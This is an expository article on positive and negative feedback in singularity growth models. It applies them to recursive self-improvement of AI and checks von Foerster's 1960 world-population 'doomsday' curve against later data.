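# Negative Feedback and Singularity Models of Recursive Self-Improvement

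## Feedback, growth curves and the claim to be judged

A singularity model of growth is an equation in which some quantity, such as the world's population or the capability of artificial intelligence, becomes infinite at a finite date. The cause is feedback, in which each advance speeds up the next. Economists have built such models to describe the long history of population and output, and computer scientists and philosophers have applied similar reasoning to machines that help to design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from signs that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Such a feedback loop could produce runaway growth, a modest speed-up or a burst that soon dies away, depending on how strong the loop is and what counteracts it.

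### Positive and negative feedback

Feedback occurs when a change in a quantity has effects that in turn act on that quantity. In positive feedback, a rise causes a further rise. In negative feedback, a rise causes something that opposes the rise or slows further growth. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, similarly defines a negative feedback as one that weakens the initial disturbance and a positive feedback as one that enhances it.

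The float valve in a water tank works by negative feedback. As the water rises, it lifts a float, the float closes the inlet, and the water stops rising.

A nuclear chain reaction works by positive feedback. A neutron splits a uranium atom, the split releases more neutrons, and those split more atoms. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the first controlled chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. Its growth depended on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. The team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor in six-inch steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, because the factor was still below one. A final, longer pull raised the factor to 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down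 28 minutes later.

Positive feedback operated in that pile throughout, even during the steps when the count levelled off. When the count did run away, its doubling time stayed constant, but a singularity requires the doubling time to get shorter.

"Positive" and "negative" describe only the direction of feedback, not whether it is desirable. A famine that checks a growing population is negative feedback, even though it is harmful. Early radio engineers used positive feedback to amplify faint signals, but it also makes a loudspeaker howl when a microphone is too close. A quantity can keep rising for a long time under negative feedback, only more slowly than it otherwise would. Most real systems contain both kinds of feedback, and the balance between them can shift as the quantity grows.

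### The growth law and its three cases

Many singularity models come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of the growing quantity, t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r sets how strongly A affects the speed, so doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r-1). The shape of the growth curve depends on whether that rate falls, holds steady or rises as A gets larger.

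- **r below 1.** The percentage growth rate falls as A rises, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. With r at 0 the growth is a straight line. With r between 0 and 1 the curve still bends upwards, and there is still positive feedback, but every exponential eventually overtakes it.
- **r equal to 1.** The percentage growth rate stays constant, and so does the doubling time. This is exponential growth, the case of Fermi's pile.
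- **r above 1.** The percentage growth rate rises without limit, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. This is hyperbolic growth.

The simplest way to see where the infinity comes from is to set r = 2 and k = 1 and to start with A = 1. The equation is then dA/dt = A^2. Consider the reciprocal, 1/A. Its rate of change is -(dA/dt)/A^2, which is exactly -1, so 1/A starts at 1 and falls in a straight line, reaching zero when t = 1. Turned the right way up again, that is

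A = 1/(1 - t)

A reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. These doublings take 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a time unit, and the full infinite series of doublings takes exactly one unit. Most of the growth comes just before t = 1. A is only 10 at t = 0.9, but it is 1,000 at t = 0.999.

The same starting values with other exponents give very different sequences:

| r | A at time t | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
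|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)^2 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 - t) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

In every row, each doubling of A takes 2/2^r times as long as the one before, because A has twice as much growing to do and grows 2^r times as fast. If r is even slightly above 1, this ratio is below 1, so the times for infinitely many doublings add up to a finite total. With r = 1.1, the ratio is about 0.93 and the singularity occurs at t = 10.

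The power law dA/dt = kA^r is convenient, but choosing it affects whether a model predicts a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an analysis of the mathematics of AI feedback loops, points out that growth can be super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential, without reaching a singularity. If dA/dt = A log(A), for example, A grows as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every date. No value of r in the power law produces this kind of growth. A modeller who uses the power law and finds super-exponential growth has therefore assumed the singularity by choosing that equation.

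### Good's argument

The best-known argument that machines could set off such growth comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

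Good's argument is sound up to the claim that the machine could design a better one, which follows more or less from the definition. An explosion also requires the process to repeat, with each machine designing the next, a step that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes as implicit in Good's idea. The gains must be large enough, and come soon enough, that each doubling takes less time than the last. In terms of the growth law, Good gave a reason to expect r to be above 0, since more capable machines should add capability faster, but no reason to expect it to be above 1.

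Later writers looked for the missing premise. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. This thesis is not quite enough, because equal percentage gains at equal intervals produce only exponential growth. For growth to be faster than that, the intervals would also have to shrink.

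Yudkowsky also sketched how "unquestionably" might be wrong. In what he called an intelligence fizzle, each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing. An AI that spends an amount of work w on improving itself then gains only about log(w), and reinvesting that gain adds so little that the process soon levels off. Against this, he pointed to the evolution of the human brain, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called his own version of that comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and neither sketch rests on measurements of AI research, but they do show that the dispute is about quantities. Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, make the same objection to Good in economic terms, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop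 runs short of something it needs.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is AI contributing to the research that produces more capable or more efficient AI, whether or not people still take part. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a similarly broad definition that includes research people still mostly do themselves and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. A program rewriting its own code is one possible form, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together.

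Many authors mean something stronger by recursive self-improvement, and for some of them the test is autonomy. *When AI builds itself* (2026), published by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". It also reports that Claude already writes most of the company's new code. Anthropic was therefore practising recursive self-improvement in the broad sense while truthfully denying that it had reached the strong one. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the piece, has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies begins to compound (recorded in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

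Others define recursive self-improvement by the strength of the feedback loop. Under the definition in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a system must help to build a successor that needs less effort for the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement out of the same resources. These gains must continue along a sequence of systems, so a single gain does not qualify. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found people using the term for any feedback at all, for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, and for fully autonomous growth. Their paper with seven co-authors, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drops the term for technical purposes. It instead examines self-sustaining acceleration, which means a rising growth rate of AI capability with compute, staff and other outside inputs held fixed.

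Autonomy and strength can vary independently. A company could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow down if each advance were much harder to find than the last. Progress could also accelerate at a company that kept people in every important role. A reader therefore can't infer anything about r from the fact that recursive self-improvement has begun, in either the broad or the autonomous sense.

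### Singularity as infinity and singularity as turning point

"Singularity" also has more than one meaning. In mathematics, a finite-time singularity is the date at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite. In writing about the future, the word usually means a turning point in history, which does not require anything to become infinite. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, recalled a conversation about how technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge used the word for a point at which people would have to discard their old models of the world. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus used it for a time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year.

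Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity". One is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is close to the opposite of hyperbolic growth. Only one, "infinite progress", matches the mathematical sense, and Sandberg thought few people, if any, found it plausible. He complained that sharing the word with mathematics had led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a curve with a vertical asymptote as enough evidence that a historical turning point is near.

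*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects the modelled quantity to reach infinity in reality. Modellers usually claim that the curve fits over some range, and fits better than equally simple alternatives, until a limit or some other unmodelled effect takes over. Some growth theorists have ruled out r above 1 in advance, arguing that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time. Sandberg objected that a simplified model need not be accurate for ever to be accurate now and in the near future.

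Sandberg is right about that, but the model's usefulness then depends on the range. If some limit stops the curve A = 1/(1 - t) at A = 1,000, the prediction of infinity is false, but the curve has correctly described a thousandfold rise, almost up to the date of the singularity. If the limit is A = 3, the curve fails at t = 2/3, before the second doubling is complete, and is not much use. The equation and the predicted date of the infinity are the same in both cases. A modeller who defends a singularity model as good "over some range", without giving the range, has made a claim that hardly any observation could refute. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues were less cautious in 1960, when they fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and put the infinity on 13 November 2026.

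Anyone judging a model of this kind has three questions to answer:

1. **What negative feedback does it contain?** Something will stop the curve short of infinity. The modeller may have included it in the equations, folded it into the value of r or left it out.
2. **How do its loops behave once delays are included?** In dA/dt = kA^r, a gain in A raises the speed of growth at that same instant. One trip round a real loop of AI research can take months or years.
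3. **What evidence would tell it from its rivals?** With k = 1 and A = 1 at the start, the first doubling takes 0.69 of a time unit if r is 1 and 0.67 if r is 1.1. Only the second of those curves has a singularity.

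## Finding the negative feedback in a singularity model

A singularity model can include negative feedback. It only has to assume that negative feedback grows more slowly than positive feedback as A rises, over the range the modeller wants to describe. A critic who says that something will slow the growth therefore also has to show that negative feedback catches up with positive feedback, and at roughly what level of A.

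### A test for any growth equation

Most kinds of negative feedback do not fit into a single power of A, so a test for them needs a more general equation than dA/dt = kA^r. That equation is

dA/dt = f(A)

where f(A) is the speed of growth at level A after all the feedback, positive and negative, has had its effect. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time dA/f(A), just as driving a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed. Adding up these times from the starting level A0 to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

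t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives two conditions for a singularity from this integral. The speed f(A) must be above zero at every level from A0 upwards, or A will get stuck or shrink. The integral must also be finite. If A0 = 1, it equals 1 when f(A) = A^2 but is infinite when f(A) = A.

Both conditions apply to the whole range of A. A stretch where f(A) is low delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. Small fluctuations or added constants usually make no difference unless they push f(A) down to zero. For equations that are too messy to integrate, *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives an upper bound on the time of the singularity. If A always grows at a rate of at least aA^p, with p above 1, the singularity comes no later than A0^(1-p)/(a(p-1)).

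The equation dA/dt = A log(A), whose solution grows super-exponentially without a singularity, narrowly fails the test. The integral of 1/(A log(A)) is log(log(A)), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit. Starting from 2, A is about 6.6 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2 and 1.1 million at t = 3. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form to a power of A above 1, partly because he doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 produces a singularity.

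Sandberg gives two equations that show how little one can tell from the early part of a curve about whether it has a singularity. If X starts at 1 in both, dX/dt = X(1 + log(X)) has no singularity, while dX/dt = X(1 + log(X)^2) becomes infinite at t = 1.57. Yet at t = 1 the curve without a singularity is ahead, at 5.6 against 4.7, and it stays ahead until about t = 1.12.

### Four forms of negative feedback

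Negative feedback can enter f(A) in four ways. Diminishing returns lower the exponent, losses subtract from the gains, a ceiling limits the level of A, and a speed limit restricts how fast A can rise. The table applies each to dA/dt = A^2, starting from A = 1.

| Negative feedback | dA/dt | A reaches 10 | A reaches 50 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A^2 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mild diminishing returns | A^1.5 | 1.37 | 1.72 | 2.00 |
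| Strong diminishing returns | A^0.9 | 2.59 | 4.79 | none |
| Small loss | A^2 - 0.5A | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Large loss | A^2 - 1.2A | never | never | none |
| Ceiling | A^2 - 0.01A^3 | 0.92 | 1.03 | none |
| Speed limit | A^2, but at most 100 | 0.90 | 1.30 | none |

Losses include wear, maintenance and anything else that takes away a share of what already exists. When A doubles, the gain A^2 quadruples but the loss 0.5A only doubles. The loss therefore cancels a shrinking fraction of the gain, from half at A = 1 to a twentieth at A = 10. It only delays the singularity, from time 1 to about 1.39.

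At A = 1, a loss of 1.2A is larger than the gain, so A shrinks towards zero. If A had started at 1.3, the gain would have been larger than the loss, and the same equation would have reached a singularity at about t = 2.1. This kind of loss creates a threshold, here at A = 1.2, below which A shrinks and above which it explodes. Jafari and colleagues find the same pattern in an equation for capital that subtracts depreciation. That equation has a singularity only if returns to capital are increasing and the starting level is high enough.

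The term 0.01A^3 behaves in the opposite way. It cancels only 1 per cent of the gain at A = 1, but half of it at A = 50 and all of it at A = 100, where growth stops. The term removes the singularity, but A still reaches 50 at about t = 1.03, compared with 0.98 without it. The percentage growth rate also keeps rising until A = 50, so A doubles more than five times, faster each time, before the negative feedback starts to lower that rate.

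Under a speed limit, A can still rise indefinitely. In the table, A grows at a rate of A^2 until A = 10, then at a constant 100 per time unit, passing 1,000 at t = 10.8. Jafari and colleagues derive such limits for AI from a data centre's power, cooling, memory and bandwidth. If each cycle of self-improvement takes some minimum time, that also imposes a speed limit.

A model can still have a singularity when negative feedback grows as fast as positive feedback, provided the negative feedback stays a fixed fraction of the positive. Subtracting 0.5A^2 from A^2 moves the singularity from t = 1 to t = 2. But a gain that exceeds the loss at every level does not guarantee a singularity. If the loss is A^2 - A, the gain A^2 is always larger, but the difference is only A, so growth is exponential. Comparing gain and loss is therefore only a quick guide, and the full test requires the integral.

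### Where the exponent comes from

Diminishing returns are easy to overlook because they leave no minus sign in the final equation. Economists usually introduce them through a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1-β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ (at most 1) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 per cent. The exponent β (above 0) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate a given team can achieve by 29 per cent.

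With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 - β. This is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to population growth.

AI changes the result because it can add to L. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A be their efficiency, meaning the amount of research they do with each unit of computing. With C units of computing, research labour is then L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

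dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1-β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ-β)

This is the power law with

r = 1 + λ - β

The model has a singularity if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.6, it has one when β = 0.5 (r = 1.1) but not when β = 0.7 (r = 0.9). In both cases, ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate work. If k is 1 and A starts at 1, A passes 1,000 at about t = 5 with r = 1.1 and at about t = 10 with r = 0.9.

Computing power C appears only in the constant at the front. When λ is 0.6, doubling C makes growth 52 per cent faster at every level of A, but it cannot raise r from 0.9 to 1.1.

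*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this equation describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour rather than in its intelligence, and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. That reading assumes that AI can already do every research task. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) instead models AI as unable to do some tasks, so running more copies does not help with them. Using his central figure for how well one task can substitute for another, if AI could do half of the tasks, even unlimited computing would raise research output to only about six times what people achieve alone. If it could do 90 per cent, the limit would be about 370 times. An explosion then requires both AI's efficiency and its share of the tasks to rise fast enough.

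### The total-elasticity condition

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition without relying on the power law. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the total elasticity of improvement to be above 1. This elasticity is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when A rises by one per cent, counting every route by which A affects it. They calculate it by multiplying the elasticities along each feedback loop and adding the results.

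In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, one loop runs directly from existing technology to new technology and has a strength of 1 - β, or 0.5. The other runs through AI labour. A one per cent rise in efficiency adds one per cent to the labour supply, which adds 0.6 per cent to the speed of improvement, so this loop has a strength of 0.6. The two add up to r, which is 1.1. The direct loop is too weak to produce a singularity on its own, and Cunningham and colleagues report the same in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

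Unlike r in the power law, the total elasticity can change as A rises. For A^2 - 0.01A^3, it starts at 1.99, falls to 1 at A = 50 and reaches 0 at A = 67. For A^2 - 0.5A, it starts at 3, higher than the 2 of the equation without the loss, even though the loss slows growth. For A log(A), it is above 1 wherever A is growing, but there is no singularity because the elasticity approaches 1. An elasticity above 1 therefore shows that growth is accelerating now, but to tell whether there is a singularity, we need the elasticity over the whole range.

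Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticity to fall in some cases, producing what they call a growth spurt. Suppose the cost of training a model is the sum of the costs of two processes, and AI helps improve only one of them. As that process gets cheaper, the other accounts for a growing share of the total, and further improvements hardly lower it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) gives a similar example, in which only nine-tenths of an algorithm can be sped up, so the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster.

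Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this kind of reversal into the equations. His model compares how much a gain in capability helps later research with how much harder it makes the next gain. Small gains amplify themselves while the help exceeds the added difficulty. In his main scenario, capability x runs from 0 now to 1 at the limit of the current approach to AI. The added difficulty is 2/(1 - x), which rises from 2 at the start to 4 at x = 0.5 and 10 at x = 0.8. If the help stayed at 5, gains would amplify themselves until x = 0.6 and die away after that. Burtsev does not treat the limit as final, because a new approach to AI could move it further out.

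### What some well-known models include

In published models the negative feedback is not always where the minus signs are. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled a computer science community of people and machines. Let c be its size, x the computing power that a dollar buys and R the rate of spending on AI. He assumed

dc/dt = Rx and d(log x)/dt = ac

so that spending enlarges the community, and a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. He set a at 0.1733, which makes x double every four years while c is 1. Combining the equations, with c and x both starting at 1, gives

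dc/dt = a(c^2 - 1)/2 + R

The -1 comes from the starting values and stays the same size however large c becomes, so it is not negative feedback. Nothing in the model opposes growth, since a given community improves computing by the same percentage each year however many of the easy improvements have already been made. Solomonoff put the singularity 4.62 years after the start for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold delays it by only about 17 years.

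Diminishing returns would make much more difference. If Jones's equation governs x, with the community supplying the research labour, then for large c the speed dc/dt rises as c to the power (1 + λ)/(1 + β). This power is above 1 only if λ exceeds β, the same condition as before. With λ = 0.6, the power is 1.07 for β = 0.5 and 0.94 for β = 0.7.

Solomonoff acknowledged what he had left out. He wrote that infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that the fall in computing costs had depended on radically new technologies. For those not yet discovered, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". His actual forecast, that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years, made clear how far he was relying on the curve. In his equation c passes 100 about six weeks before the singularity, so he was relying on the curve almost to its end.

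The other models here come from Sandberg's survey. Michael Kremer's 1993 model of population and technology reduces to dL/dt = kL^2, where L is population. Nothing in that equation opposes growth, but its derivation does contain negative feedback. Each extra worker adds less output than the last, and population stays at the number that technology can support at a subsistence income. Technology improves faster when there are more people, however, so this limit keeps rising. The strength of the diminishing returns to labour affects only k, so it can change the date of the singularity but cannot prevent it.

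A model by Andrey Korotayev, which Francis Heylighen later took up, has a visible ceiling and still has a singularity:

dN/dt = a(bT - N)N and dT/dt = cNT

N is population, T is technology, and the ceiling bT is the largest population that technology can support. With T fixed, N would level off at bT. But people improve technology, which raises the ceiling. Population settles at a fixed fraction of the ceiling, a/(a + c), and then grows at a rate of cN^2. A ceiling therefore prevents a singularity only if the growth it limits cannot raise it fast enough.

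In a model of city growth, the gains rise faster than city size, while the cost of maintaining infrastructure rises in proportion to it. As in A^2 - 0.5A, a large enough city heads for a singularity. The researchers who proposed the model expected resources to run out before a city got there, and growth to turn into collapse, unless innovations kept relaxing the limits at shorter and shorter intervals. The growth equation does not include the resource limit they thought decisive.

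Other modellers put the decisive limit into the equations. In the logistic equation, dX/dt = r(K - X)X, growth per unit of X falls steadily as X rises and reaches zero at K. Von Foerster's population curve instead assumes that growth per head rises with population. Rein Taagepera's population model grows hyperbolically at first, but it includes a maximum growth rate and resource depletion, and it has no singularity. Sergei Kapitza removed the singularity from a hyperbolic population model by limiting growth to the finite rate at which people can reproduce.

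### Bostrom's recalcitrance and Thorstad's objection

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put both kinds of feedback into one ratio. The speed at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit.

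Suppose optimization power is proportional to intelligence, I, because the system does its own design work. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance is constant. In Bostrom's example, recalcitrance is instead 1/I, which gives dI/dt = I^2 and a singularity after 18 months.

Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit, not per doubling, so its rapid fall doesn't mean that doublings get easier. A system at level 100 has to gain 100 units to double, while a system at level 1 has to gain only one, so every doubling takes the same effort if recalcitrance is 1/I. In Jones's terms, Bostrom assumed that λ is 1 and β is 0, which makes r equal to 2.

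Bostrom's evidence was Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years. If the effort behind it stayed roughly constant, recalcitrance fell as 1/I. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that hardware capacity does not measure intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that the record would not support even exponential growth on Bostrom's own model.

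The 18-fold rise does not support that conclusion by itself. Capacity that doubles every two years from 1971 to 2014 doubles about 21 times, a three-million-fold increase. Each doubling therefore needed about 14 per cent more research but added twice as many units as the one before. Effort per unit, which is what Bostrom meant by recalcitrance, fell more than 100,000-fold, roughly as I^-0.8 instead of I^-1. This lowers r from 2 to about 1.8. Thorstad is right that Bostrom got the history wrong, but for hardware the correction is small.

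The argument that hardware is not intelligence is a stronger objection. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

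The computer scientist Ed Felten had turned the same observation about chess into a counterexample to Good on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. Chess programs' ratings rose in a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Suppose that designing machines is like this, so that the speed of improvement depends only on the logarithm of intelligence:

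dI/dt = log(I)

Intelligence then grows roughly as t log(t), only slightly faster than linearly. If it starts at 2, it reaches 100 after about 29 time units and 1,000 after about 177. More intelligent machines improve faster in this model, so Good's positive feedback is present, but it is far too weak to cause an explosion.

Felten's equation is a sound counterexample to Good's "unquestionably", but chess is weak evidence that machine design follows it. The usual chess rating scale is logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above another should win 64 per cent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same amount. When ratings rise in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Felten thought that ratings were the natural measure, and he accepted that nobody could know for sure whether machine design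 had similar diminishing returns.

A change of scale cannot settle whether there is a singularity, because if computing power becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. The answer depends on how much more research a better machine can do. In the hardware example, each doubling of capacity would have to yield at least 14 per cent more research for machines to keep up the pace by themselves, and progress would accelerate if it yielded more than that. If research ability rose only with the logarithm of the transistor count, it would have risen about threefold while the need for research rose 18-fold, and progress would have slowed.

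The best reply to Thorstad therefore accepts that ideas get harder to find. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AI researchers will face it too, and that even a mild decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. Both points can be true in a model with a singularity, because the supply of AI research also compounds. Tadepalli assumes throughout that β is above 0, and still gets an explosion whenever AI's efficiency and its share of the research tasks both improve fast enough to outweigh β.

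This reply shows that an explosion is possible, but not that it is likely. It also assumes that λ and β stay constant. The singularity hypothesis needs growth to continue over many orders of magnitude, so Thorstad is right to ask for evidence over that whole range. Tadepalli expresses the balance as a return to research, which must be above 1 for both efficiency and capability for an explosion to occur. His central estimates are 1.07 and 3.45, and the model explodes in 49 per cent of his simulations.

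## Checking a fitted curve against its date: world population and 13 November 2026

One well-known singularity date has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to past estimates of the world's population in *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*, and found that the curve went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 was about 8.3 billion, according to *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), a report on United Nations projections in the Austrian newspaper Kurier.

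The forecast depended on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who helped found cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, did not expect that to happen. TIME (1960) reported that he used the equation to draw attention to the trouble accelerating growth would bring. The useful questions are therefore how long the curve stayed accurate, why it stopped being accurate, and how early anyone could have noticed.

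### From the logistic curve to the doomsday equation

The article starts with a population in what it calls paradise, where food is unlimited and nobody gets in anybody else's way. Births exceed deaths by a fixed amount per head, a, and growth is exponential:

dN/dt = aN

The usual way to add negative feedback is the logistic equation, in which the per-capita growth rate a falls as the population N rises: a = a0 - a1N. It fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

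Von Foerster and his co-authors wrote that equation down and then replaced it. They argued that creatures without much communication have to compete with one another, whereas people can form coalitions, and that a larger coalition may cope better with its environment. They therefore made a rise with numbers:

a = a0 N^(1/k)

Putting this into dN/dt = aN gives the power law with r = 1 + 1/k. Its solution is

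N = K/(t0 - t)^k

where t0 is the date of the singularity and K is a constant. If k is 1, then r is 2, and this is the curve A = 1/(1 - t) in different units.

The final equation has no separate term opposing growth, but a is births minus deaths, so it already combines everything that helps growth with everything that hinders it. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" does not deny that crowding does harm, but its equation assumes that the benefits of a larger population always outweigh the harm, by a widening margin.

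### The fit

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958, after discarding those that seemed to be copies of others. A least-squares fit gave them three values:

- t0 = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- K = 1.79 × 10^11, plus or minus 0.14 × 10^11
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The root mean square error was about 7 per cent, and r comes out at 2.01.

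The exact day was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, with a margin of 5.5 years either way, from 2021 to 2032. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), pointed out that this margin gives no support to any particular day.

On this curve, population doubles whenever the time left until 13 November 2026 falls by about half. Counting from 1960, the doublings come in 1994, 2010 and 2019.

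Von Foerster and colleagues thought the extrapolation was safe because it went only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Although the extrapolation was short in years, it covered an enormous increase in population. The curve rises from about 95 million in the year 0 to 2.7 billion in 1958, which is a little under five doublings. It then needs infinitely many doublings in the next 69 years. The margin of 5.5 years accounts for how far the estimates scatter around the curve, but not for the chance that the curve will stop applying.

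Run backwards, the formula in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the estimated age of the universe at the time. The paper notes that its assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back, but it gives no similar limit for large populations.

### The population servo

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" leaves negative feedback out of its equation, but its last section proposes that people add it on purpose with a "population servo", or "peoplo-stat". A servo compares a quantity with a target and acts to close the gap, as a thermostat does with temperature.

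Population stays constant only when *a* is zero, which means the birth rate equals the death rate, or one divided by the average life span. If people live 50 years on average, that is 20 births a year per thousand people. Nobody wanted to shorten lives, so the control had to act on births. In 1960 it would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. The paper put less emphasis on which population level to choose than on finding a way to hold it, and warned that delay would make the task harder because the gap between births and deaths was widening.

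They were vague about the means, mentioning legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as suggestions that others had made. The historian Alan MacEachern has searched von Foerster's papers for his own view. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, by MacEachern, describes a letter in which von Foerster wholeheartedly agreed with a Canadian woman who wanted women to be free to decide how many children to bear. MacEachern found nothing in the papers to suggest that von Foerster favoured coercion.

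### How the forecast fared

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' estimates from its 2024 revision. Populations are in billions. The growth figures are yearly averages since the row above.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Growth in formula | Actual growth | Singularity date implied by actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | | | |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2017 |
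| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2038 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 2063 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 6.8% | 1.2% | 2090 |

For about 30 years the populations in the second and third columns supported von Foerster over his critics. MacEachern's SciTechDaily article *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts that *Science* printed letters from mathematicians and demographers who called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Von Foerster alone wrote the replies, which carried all three authors' names and defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026).

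Dorn was wrong about how long it would take. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's bibliography (*Papers on World Population*) lists two later checks in *Science*. James Serrin asked in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby's own 1987 note was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By UN estimates, population was 13 per cent above the formula in 1975, and in 1987 it reached 5 billion, against 4.7 billion in the formula. According to SciTechDaily, the equation did better than most demographers' projections throughout the 1970s and 1980s.

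The same article puts the end of this run at about 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. These accounts differ little, because the formula and the UN estimate were both close to 5.7 billion in mid-1994. By 1997 the formula had reached 6.2 billion, while Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) gave the world's population as 5.8 billion.

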